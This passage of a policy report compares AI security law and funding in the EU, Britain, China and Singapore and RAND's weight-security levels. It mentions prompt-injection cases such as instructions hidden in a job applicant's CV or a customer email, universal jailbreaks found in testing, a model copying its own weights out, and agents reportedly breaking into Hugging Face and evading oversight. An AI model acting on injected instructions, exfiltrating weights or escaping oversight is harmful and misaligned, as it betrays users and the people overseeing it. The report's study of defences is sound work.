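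The act also requires makers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This is hard to achieve for products that use language models because nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. However, the act defines a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. A maker could therefore argue that its email assistant complies because the assistant cannot send messages or open confidential files, whatever an attacker tells it. It would be good if regulators accepted this argument, but they might instead settle for a filter that blocks older attacks.

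NIS2 is less specific about AI. It requires organisations to manage risks to their networks and information systems, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents. A hospital's AI tools are part of its information systems, so these duties cover them. But the directive mentions AI only as a way to improve cyber defence, and a hospital could write a reasonable NIS2 policy without considering what its AI assistant is allowed to do.

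### Article 12: when one law counts as meeting another

A high-risk AI system can also be a product with digital elements, in which case its maker has to meet two sets of cybersecurity requirements. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act reduces the duplication. The system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if:

1. the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements
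2. the maker's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that act's requirements
3. the EU declaration of conformity, in which the maker formally states that the product complies, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The last condition is the most important for AI. The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements are general, such as access control, encryption and security updates, and a maker could meet them while selling a model trained on poisoned data. A recital, which is explanatory text at the start of the law, states that the maker's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, but recitals guide how courts interpret a law and do not create duties by themselves. Article 12 will let makers skip the AI-specific work if authorities accept a one-sentence assurance in the declaration, but will only spare them from proving the same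 thing twice if authorities ask for evidence that they tested for poisoning.

Article 12 does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the maker still has to meet those parts of Article 15 separately.

The AI Act's procedure normally determines who assesses a product with high-risk AI. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the maker assesses its own product. Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical", for instance because they manage networks, are an exception if the AI Act would let the maker assess them alone. The Cyber Resilience Act's own procedures then apply to the cybersecurity part, and these can require an outside assessor. This prevents a company from avoiding a security assessment by adding high-risk AI to its product.

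In 2026 the EU copied the rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends and delays parts of the AI Act, says this was meant to make the link more visible, not to change it.

Article 12 will mostly matter for ordinary software with a high-risk use. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles covered by EU safety rules and certified aviation products. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a list of products that Article 15 does not directly govern, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

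### Two AI products in one hospital

Suppose a large hospital buys two AI products. One flags possible tumours on chest scans, and the other is an app that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. Both are high-risk, but only the scan reader is a medical device.

| | Scan reader | Recruitment app |
|---|---|---|
| Main laws for the maker | Medical Devices Regulation and AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act |
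| Can Article 12 help? | No | Yes |
| Who assesses it | Usually an independent "notified body" | The maker |
| Article 15 applies from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Maker reports an attack to | The national medical device authority, if it causes a serious incident | The national incident response team and the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
| Hospital reports a significant incident to | The authority or response team named in national NIS2 law | The same |

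If an applicant hid instructions in a CV that made the recruitment app reveal other people's applications, its maker would probably have to report an actively exploited vulnerability. The maker would send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. Since prompt injection has no complete fix, a restriction on what the app could open would presumably have to count as the mitigation. For a severe incident in which no vulnerability was exploited, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

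The maker files each report once, through the Single Reporting Platform, which sends it to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team in the country where the maker has its main EU establishment. A maker with no EU establishment usually reports in the country of its authorised representative. The platform is running, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The maker must also inform affected users. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations supporting open-source software must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

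From December 2027 the maker might also have to file a separate AI Act report with the national market surveillance authority, for example if the attack led the app to discriminate against some applicants. If the incident were significant, NIS2 would require the hospital to send an early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours. The hospital would normally also have to report the leak of personal data to the data protection authority, which could bring the total for one malicious CV to four reports.

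If someone tampered with the scan reader so that it missed tumours, the maker would have to report serious harm to the medical device authority, generally within 15 days and sooner after a death. For medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to warn cybersecurity authorities about an exploited flaw within 24 hours would not apply, although it does apply to the maker of software that ranks job applicants.

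In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025), the Commission tried to move medical devices to the same list as machinery, outside most of the AI Act. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected that change in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, and devices remain fully covered. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives 2 August 2028 as the compliance date for most AI-enabled devices.

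The rest of the proposal is still under discussion. According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, it would require device makers to notify response teams and ENISA of vulnerabilities and severe incidents, but would give them up to 30 days to do so. This would fill the gap in the example, although 30 days is a long time for other hospitals to keep using a device that attackers know how to manipulate. Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

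The proposal would also put some lower-risk medical software in a lower class. A device is high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs an outside assessment, so software that dropped into a class without one would no longer have to meet the security requirements in Article 15, unless its use was on the Act's separate list. The Omnibus could also narrow Article 15's reach. It requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where some AI Act requirements need not apply because other product laws already give equivalent protection.

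### General-purpose models and their weights

A company other than the hospital's two suppliers may have trained the model it uses. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for providers of models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that leading models passed some time ago.

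Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them for weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The related recital refers to model theft, accidental leaks and the protection of weights. Article 55 is closer to a general duty to protect model weights than anything in American law, since section 1513 of the 2026 US defence act applies only to the Pentagon's suppliers and its rules do not yet exist. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a line-by-line markup, shows no changes to Article 55.

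"Adequate" is as vague as "appropriate", so a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 provides the detail. Developers that sign the code set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. They also agree to protect unreleased weights with measures such as encryption and strict access limits. The code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including any in which the model copies its own weights out of the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

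The code has less legal force than a European standard would. The European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Developers can use an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not by itself establish that they comply. They can also use another method and justify it to the AI Office, which has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

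The code does not specify how far a developer must go to stop the best-resourced states. It also stops requiring a developer to protect a model's weights once the developer has published them, which is sensible because anyone can then download them.

The duties are harder to apply to models that a developer uses only internally. They cover models on the EU market, but OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the code, developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But if a company never intends to sell a model in Europe, it can reasonably argue that Article 55 does not apply.

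### When the duties start

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for many high-risk systems were originally due to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including security for those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine developers of those models |
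| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The delay was 16 months for high-risk uses and a year for regulated products. Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act now happen to start within nine days of each other for software like the recruitment app, so its maker can prepare for both at once.

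The rules are much more lenient for older systems. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a scan reader in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 15. This spares companies from recertifying products that already work, but it also gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged. The Commission should make clear that security improvements do not count as significant changes, because otherwise some makers will have a reason to avoid making them.

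NIS2 is a directive, so each member state had to pass its own law to implement it by October 2024. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully done so.

### The missing standard and the Cybersecurity Act

EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies. Once the Commission has cited a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The standard gives small firms a concrete specification to build to and assessors one to check against.

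The relevant standard for Article 15 is prEN 18282, a set of cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025, but this one was still a draft when the EU postponed the high-risk rules in summer 2026. The Omnibus gives late standards as a main reason for the postponement, along with the late appointment of national authorities. A separate European standard, based on the British government's code of practice, sets baseline security requirements for AI but does not bring the same legal presumption.

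A finished standard could settle many questions that Article 15 leaves open, such as which attacks a maker must test for, how often it must test, and what evidence of the training data's origin is enough. Without one, two notified bodies could examine the same scan-reading system and reach different conclusions.

The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave ENISA a permanent mandate and created a system of EU security certificates. Under the AI Act, such a certificate can count as proof of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so far as it covers them. But the first EU-wide scheme is for hardware and software in general, and it was not designed to test whether someone has poisoned a model.

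In January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act and amending NIS2 to simplify it. The new act would speed up the preparation of certification schemes, expand ENISA's role and let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors. The faster timetable matters most for AI, because the EU has taken years to agree on some earlier schemes, and a test for AI agents would be obsolete after that long. The supplier restrictions are not specific to AI but could affect AI components from China.

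### The money

EU funding for cybersecurity comes mainly from Horizon Europe, which pays for research, and Digital Europe, which helps organisations adopt technology. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre in Bucharest manages much of the cybersecurity money in both, with help from a coordination centre in each country.

In June 2025 the Commission announced €145.5 million in cybersecurity calls from the two programmes. The table compares the parts most relevant here with an earlier call on securing AI and with ENISA's budget.

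| Item | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe, "Security of robust AI systems" (2023) | €15 million | Securing AI |
| Horizon Europe, generative AI for cybersecurity (2025) | €40 million | Mostly AI for cyber defence |
| Digital Europe, hospitals and healthcare providers (2025) | €30 million | Cybersecurity in general |
| ENISA's annual budget (2025) | Between €25 million and €30 million | Cybersecurity in general |

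As in the United States, the larger sum labelled as AI funding was for using AI in defence. These few funding calls are a small sample, and research on AI safety or reliability elsewhere in Horizon Europe may also improve security.

The hospital funding is worth having, but it is small. The EU has several thousand hospitals, and even if only 1,000 shared the money equally, each would get €30,000. The funding is also for general security, so the hospital in the example might spend it on better backups, probably a sensible choice, and do nothing to secure its AI tools.

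Applicants do not normally have to prove that they comply with NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act or Article 15 to receive one of these grants. Grant agreements do include a general requirement to obey the law, and some cybersecurity calls exclude organisations controlled from outside the EU. The main link between these laws and the funding is that the grants help organisations meet duties they already have. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, presents Digital Europe as a source of financial and technical support for small companies that have to comply.

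This arrangement makes more sense in Europe than it would in the United States. The PILLAR Act would use grant conditions to keep insecure products out of American towns because no general law does so. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will make it illegal to sell many such products anywhere in the EU. Governments must also consider the act's requirements when they buy products it covers. Grant conditions could still be useful for matters that product law does not cover, such as how many patient records a hospital lets its AI assistant open.

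The budget for enforcement is more worrying. ENISA's annual budget is only about 1 percent of CISA's. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because national agencies do most of the operational work in Europe, but ENISA now has to run a reporting platform for manufacturers across the whole market. The Cyber Resilience Act states that this requires "appropriate resources" and leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but gives no figure. Like an American authorisation, both clauses assign work whose funding depends on a later decision.

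Companies will cover some of the cost. The AI Office will oversee outside assessments of certain high-risk systems built on a developer's own general-purpose model, and the developer will pay the fees. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, governments should also consider spending revenue from fines on cybersecurity, including training and help for small firms. However, that revenue would be unpredictable and would fall if companies obeyed the law.

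### Binding duties against overlap and delay

The best argument for the European approach is that it applies to companies that have no other reason to follow its security requirements. A developer that sells a powerful model in the EU has to protect it, and one that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its app has to report it within a day. These duties apply equally to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. As with Pentagon contracts, better protection of a model's weights would also benefit customers outside the EU.

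Overlapping duties are the most common complaint. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that many manufacturers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act are also covered by NIS2. A company might have to report one attack to several authorities, under different definitions and deadlines, while its security staff are still trying to stop it. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts on medical regulation at a conference in Barcelona called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare.

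Some of this duplication is easy to remove without weakening protection. A company could fill in one form, and software could send the relevant parts to each authority. The Cyber Resilience Act encourages countries to consider a single national entry point, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed an EU-wide one in a separate part of its Digital Omnibus package. Merging the reporting duties would be a mistake, because the hospital knows which patients an attack affected, while the maker knows which other customers have the same flaw.

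Late standards are the more serious problem. When a law requires only an "appropriate" level of security, companies have little guidance on how to comply, and careless ones can dispute what the law requires. The EU reasonably postponed duties that nobody could explain how to meet, but the delay also reduced the pressure to finish the standards. NIST, by contrast, has fairly detailed drafts that nobody has to follow. The EU and NIST are working on many of the same attacks, so European assessors could use NIST's catalogue of attacks while they wait for their own standard.

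Uneven enforcement could then undo some of the benefit. Each country has its own market surveillance authorities, which may never contact a company that assesses its own recruitment app. If a few countries lack staff who can test a model, a product with weak security can enter the market there and be sold in all 27 member states. The AI Office avoids this problem for general-purpose models because it supervises them centrally. It will also supervise many AI systems that come from the same developer as their underlying model, but not medical devices or systems in critical infrastructure, where a successful attack could do the most harm.

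## AI security in British, Chinese and Singaporean cybersecurity policy

Britain left the EU before any of these laws passed and has not copied them. Its main document on securing AI is a voluntary code that is now a European standard but not a law. China has added AI to its main cybersecurity law, although the new article imposes no duties on companies. Singapore publishes guidelines and pays part of the cost when small firms hire someone to improve their security.

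### The British code

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, which run from staff training to the disposal of old models. The government argues that AI needs its own code because risks like data poisoning and indirect prompt injection set it apart from ordinary software. But it describes the code as an addendum to its code of practice for software, so a company that sells AI products should follow both.

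Each principle applies mainly to certain groups. "Developers" create or adapt a model or system, "system operators" deploy one in their own infrastructure, and "data custodians" keep data accurate and control who can use it. One organisation can have several roles. Fixed roles make it much easier here to see who has to do what, although NIST worried that they would make its Cyber AI Profile rigid.

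Suppose a water company buys an AI agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. The supplier adapted a freely available model and counts as the developer. The table shows what some of the provisions would mean in this case.

| Provision | Who carries it out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6: give the system only the permissions it needs | Supplier and water company | The agent can refund a bill but cannot open staff records |
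| 3.2: pass on threats that the developer cannot resolve | Supplier, then water company | The supplier warns that an email with hidden instructions could fool the agent |
| 7.2: justify the use of a poorly documented model | Water company | The company records why it accepted the model and what it did to limit the risk |
| 8.2: document where public training data came from | Supplier | If someone reports a poisoned website, the supplier can check whether it used the site |
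| 12.1: log system and user actions | Water company | Investigators can trace a refund to the email that caused it |

Provision 3.2 suits prompt injection well because it assumes that some threats have no fix. Provision 2.2 is less realistic. Under it, developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, which no supplier can honestly promise for a language model. The code acknowledges elsewhere that AI systems remain riskier even with controls.

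The code also covers vendors that replace a model without the customer installing anything, a problem that Salahuddin and colleagues found in older supplier rules. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and operators must tell users before updating a model.

The code, however, contains very little on model weights. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential, but the code does not specify these protections, so it offers almost no guidance to a company worried about theft by a foreign state. It also has no separate provisions on agents. The National Cyber Security Centre gave separate advice on agents in August 2026, which *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises as sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), human oversight and tight access controls.

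"Shall" marks a requirement in the code and "should" a recommendation, but a company that ignores both breaks no law.

### From code to European standard

The government always intended the code to be a first draft of a more international standard. When the British technology department (DSIT, 2025) published the code, it announced that it would submit the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members come from well beyond the EU.

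ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 that broke the 13 principles down into 72 items an organisation can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. It adopted the text as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, a deadline that does not apply to companies.

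Most of the standard's provisions are almost word for word the same as those in the British code. The main additions concern how the standard fits with other documents. It notes that developers can be "providers" under the EU's AI Act and that operators can be "deployers", and it refers to a companion specification on assessing whether a system conforms. This specification matters because a customer who wants proof of compliance needs an agreed way to check it.

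The standard still has no legal backing. Estonia adopted it on 31 December 2025, but the catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. Following the standard therefore gives a company no legal presumption that it meets Article 15 of the AI Act.

But a standard is easier than a government code to write into a contract, especially between companies in different countries. It can also spread to suppliers, since organisations that use an outside provider "should ensure" that the provider adheres to it too. If the water company adopted the standard, its supplier would probably have to do the same.

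### Does the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill make it binding?

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, had no provisions on AI, although it could lead to rules on AI security. The bill updates regulations from 2018 that require operators of essential services, such as water and electricity, to manage risks to their computer systems. It extends the regulations to large data centres, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium providers of outsourced IT services, as a minister explained in a House of Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief.

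The water company's refund agent is part of its computer systems, so the general duty already covers it, but only in broad terms, as the EU's NIS2 does.

The code could acquire legal force through the rules on suppliers. The UK government plans to use secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an act) to set out how regulated organisations must manage supply chain risks. The measures could include contractual requirements and security checks. If a regulator treated EN 304 223 as good evidence of a supplier's security, the water company would have a strong reason to demand compliance with it. Regulators would also be able to designate "critical suppliers" and impose mandatory requirements on them. Such suppliers could in principle include an AI company that many utilities depend on.

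In October 2026 the government decided that the bill should deal with AI more directly. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, argues in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own systems. The Cabinet Office's accompanying press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), describes plans to consider how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. These include cases in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, which would cover an incident like OpenAI's.

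A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with a consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith's (2026) account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* is more alarming. It says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

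These accounts are compatible, because a clause can have a modest purpose and still be broad. The secondary legislation will determine how much of the power ministers use, so Parliament would be granting the power before seeing the detail. However, a power that applied only domestically would be almost useless, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance information site, reported in August that the bill had passed the Commons and was due to become law in late 2026, but that most of its effects would not be felt until about 2028.

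### What Britain spends

Britain has spent much more on testing AI than on helping companies follow the code. The AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, has reported a budget of £66 million a year, more than eight times the $10 million that Congress allowed for NIST's equivalent centre in fiscal 2024. Narayan says the institute has more than 100 technical specialists.

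Britain's AI Security Institute spends only part of its funding on securing AI. It also studies whether models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and it funds research on alignment. Its most relevant work is testing safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says it found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. Experts took about ten minutes to find one for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This is good evidence that developers can make such attacks harder but had not stopped them.

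Developers have given the institute access by agreement, so it has depended on their cooperation. The powers that Smith describes could change this.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research is closer to the subject of the code but much smaller. It studies how attackers might use AI and how to protect AI systems. The British government announced it in November 2024 with £8.22 million in initial funding. Its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.

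The British government is piloting AI for cyber defence. The Cabinet Office says the pilots have helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, but this work does not make the government's own chatbots safer. The UK's code of practice for AI cyber security came with an implementation guide but no grants, so a water company, for example, would have to pay for the logging and testing from its customers' bills.

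### China's amended Cybersecurity Law

In October 2025 the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress amended the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 is the first in the law to deal with AI. Under it, the state supports research on algorithms, develops training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision. The state also supports the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

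Article 20 covers industrial policy, the security of AI and the use of AI in cyber defence in a few lines. It makes commitments only on behalf of the state, so a company cannot violate it. It mainly gives regulators a stronger basis for writing more specific rules.

The older parts of China's Cybersecurity Law have more practical effect. They require "network operators", which covers almost any company with an online service, to prevent intrusions, encrypt and back up important data, and keep network logs for at least six months. An AI provider must do all of this for its servers. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which would hurt a small company but is minor for a large AI developer.

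A separate regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, explicitly covers AI and has been in force since August 2023. A provider whose public service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public. They would therefore not cover a Chinese developer that tested unreleased agents, as OpenAI did in July 2026, until it launched a product.

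### Standards and the meaning of *anquan*

China's national standards specify what a security assessment should contain. The most important, GB/T 45654-2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so companies are not legally required to follow it. In practice, though, a company needs to register, and officials judge applications against these requirements, so a provider that ignored them would put its launch at serious risk.

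The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document that set unusually precise thresholds, which are easier to check than any requirements British developers have. Providers had to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample was illegal or harmful. They also had to test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable.

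However, most of these numbers measure content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the 31 risks include political subversion, discrimination and breaches of commercial ethics. A chatbot could pass every question and still obey instructions hidden in a customer's email. The 2024 document did contain some security measures, such as separating the training environment from the one that serves users, backing up models, and monitoring inputs for injection attacks, but it set no pass mark for any of them.

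The AI Safety Governance Framework is broader and entirely voluntary. A national standards committee published the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later. It links risks to technical and organisational countermeasures. Many of these risks also appear in NIST's taxonomy, including poisoned data, adversarial inputs, backdoors and supply chain weaknesses. The second version puts more emphasis on open models and on people losing control of AI systems. The framework is most useful as a guide to what Chinese officials may regulate next.

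On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The life-cycle approach could close the gap before release, since it would cover training and internal testing as well as public services. The announcement itself creates no new duty for companies, and until the standards appear it is unclear whether they will cover protecting models from attack, controlling what models produce, or both.

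### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, along with a longer companion guide of possible measures. The guidelines follow a system from planning through development, deployment and operation to disposal, much as the British code does. Singapore's agency had co-signed the secure AI development guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2023, which helps explain the resemblance.

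Singapore's approach gives more weight to each organisation's own risk assessment. A company first identifies the security risks of its system, then decides which to address, picks suitable measures from the companion guide, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A shop whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours could need just a few basic measures, while a bank whose agent can move money would need many more. This suits small firms, but it relies on them to recognise their own risks, and a firm that underestimates prompt injection when identifying risks will later choose the wrong measures.

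In October 2025 the agency released a draft addendum on agents for consultation. It recommends mapping an agent's workflow to find where the risks arise. For the water company's refund agent, the map would show untrusted emails entering at one end and a payment tool at the other. Just before the payment tool would be a good place to require human approval. Another Singaporean body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. Besides technical controls, it covers human accountability and limits on what agents may do.

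All of this is voluntary. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act has no AI-specific requirements, though its general duties for owners of critical information infrastructure would cover an AI tool inside a power company's control system.

Singapore does more than Britain to help ordinary firms pay for cybersecurity. In 2025 the Cyber Security Agency extended its two certification marks, Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust, to cover AI security. Small and medium-sized firms can get a subsidy of up to 70 percent of the cost of a consultant who reviews their security and prepares them for Cyber Essentials. The subsidy is for cybersecurity in general, so a firm could use it without addressing AI, but a firm with an AI tool can ask the consultant about securing it.

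Singapore's government offers free testing software and a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, which covers problems including data leaks and adversarial prompts. In 2022 it also set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with S$50 million for research on several kinds of trustworthy technology. The centre now serves as the country's AI safety institute.

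### How the three compare

| | United Kingdom | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary code and standard; AI powers proposed in a bill | Binding registration for many public AI services; recommended standards that officials rely on | Voluntary guidelines |
| Testing | A government institute tests leading models by agreement | Providers test themselves and regulators review the results | Firms test themselves, with free government tools |
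| Public money | £66 million a year for the institute; an initial £8.22 million for the research laboratory | No comparable national figure | Up to 70 percent of a consultant's fee for small firms; S$50 million for a research centre |
| Hard to check from outside | How many companies follow the code | Test results, and why regulators refuse a service | How many firms follow the guidelines |

Of the three countries, only China can keep an AI service off the market for failing a security assessment, which is a much stronger incentive than anything in the British or Singaporean documents. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of registered services, 346 of them by the end of March 2025, but not their test results or the applications it rejected. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether regulators have ever refused a model because it was easy to hijack.

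The enforcement that China publicises appears to focus on content. In June 2025 the regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign on AI misuse, whose targets included unregistered services and face-swapping tools. Regulators may also be enforcing security rules privately, as they do in many countries, but the published figures are not evidence that Chinese model weights or agents are well protected.

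Britain and Singapore disclose more about their AI security requirements than about how well companies and products meet them. The British code is public, but the government has no register of companies that follow it, and a supplier can advertise compliance without an outside assessment. The AI Security Institute publishes a good deal of its research, but developers cooperate partly because it keeps some findings confidential, so customers may never learn which product failed a particular test. Singapore's certification marks are more useful to buyers because an independent assessor checks them, although a mark that covers a firm's whole security programme does not show how its chatbot would respond to a malicious email.

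## Who pays to protect frontier AI developers from state attackers

Neither the EU's nor the UK's code of practice settles how far a developer must go to stop the best-resourced states from stealing its model weights. Stopping such a state would take isolated data centres, specially designed chips and vetted staff. Some security researchers argue that developers will not buy this protection on their own, and that governments should pay for part of it.

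### RAND's five security levels

Most of this debate uses a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees. It then grouped attackers by resources and described the security needed to stop each group. Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The times in the last column are estimates from Gekker and colleagues' July 2026 paper.

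| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example measures | Estimated time to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; logs of who opens sensitive files | – |
| SL-2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews | – |
| SL-3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security | About one year |
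| SL-4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers | Two to three years |
| SL-5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers | At least five years, with government help |

The speed limit in SL-4 relies on the large size of model weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second, copying them out would take about six months, which gives the security team a good chance to notice. The same connection could carry only about 20,000 words of output per second, plenty for a research group but far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits are practical.

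RAND concluded in 2024 that SL-5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted a more detailed version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with developers' security staff. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Any system with direct access to the weights would sit in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, with no connection to outside networks. They acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, so that existing catalogue of controls is useful even at this level of security.

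Gekker and colleagues think developers can reach SL-3 and SL-4 with private investment. They estimate that a developer that started work on SL-5 in July 2026 would reach it in mid-2031 at the earliest. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to switch to SL-5 within six months of deciding to. Neither date comes from a detailed calculation, but a government should plan around the later one because it is an estimate rather than a goal. Both groups agree that work on the slowest parts, such as buildings and new chip designs, has to start years before anyone needs them.

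A more basic disagreement is whether SL-5 is needed or would work. RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels. At the highest level, some thought the SL-3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. If either group is right, spending public money on SL-5 would be a mistake.

### What levels have developers reached?

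Developers do not generally publish their RAND security level, and no public audit establishes it. The most direct estimate comes from a talk titled *Security*, in which a leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL-2 and moving to SL-3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL-4.

Developers' published commitments are only a rough guide to their security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers promise stronger protection for weights as their models become more dangerous. But Sella Nevo's 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL-2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's policy committed it to no specific security measures for comparable models. Anthropic released its Sonnet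 4.5 model under the ASL-3 standard, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), but ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model without permission is much less serious than stealing its weights, but the breach suggests some weakness in practice, because a developer at SL-3 should control its suppliers' access.

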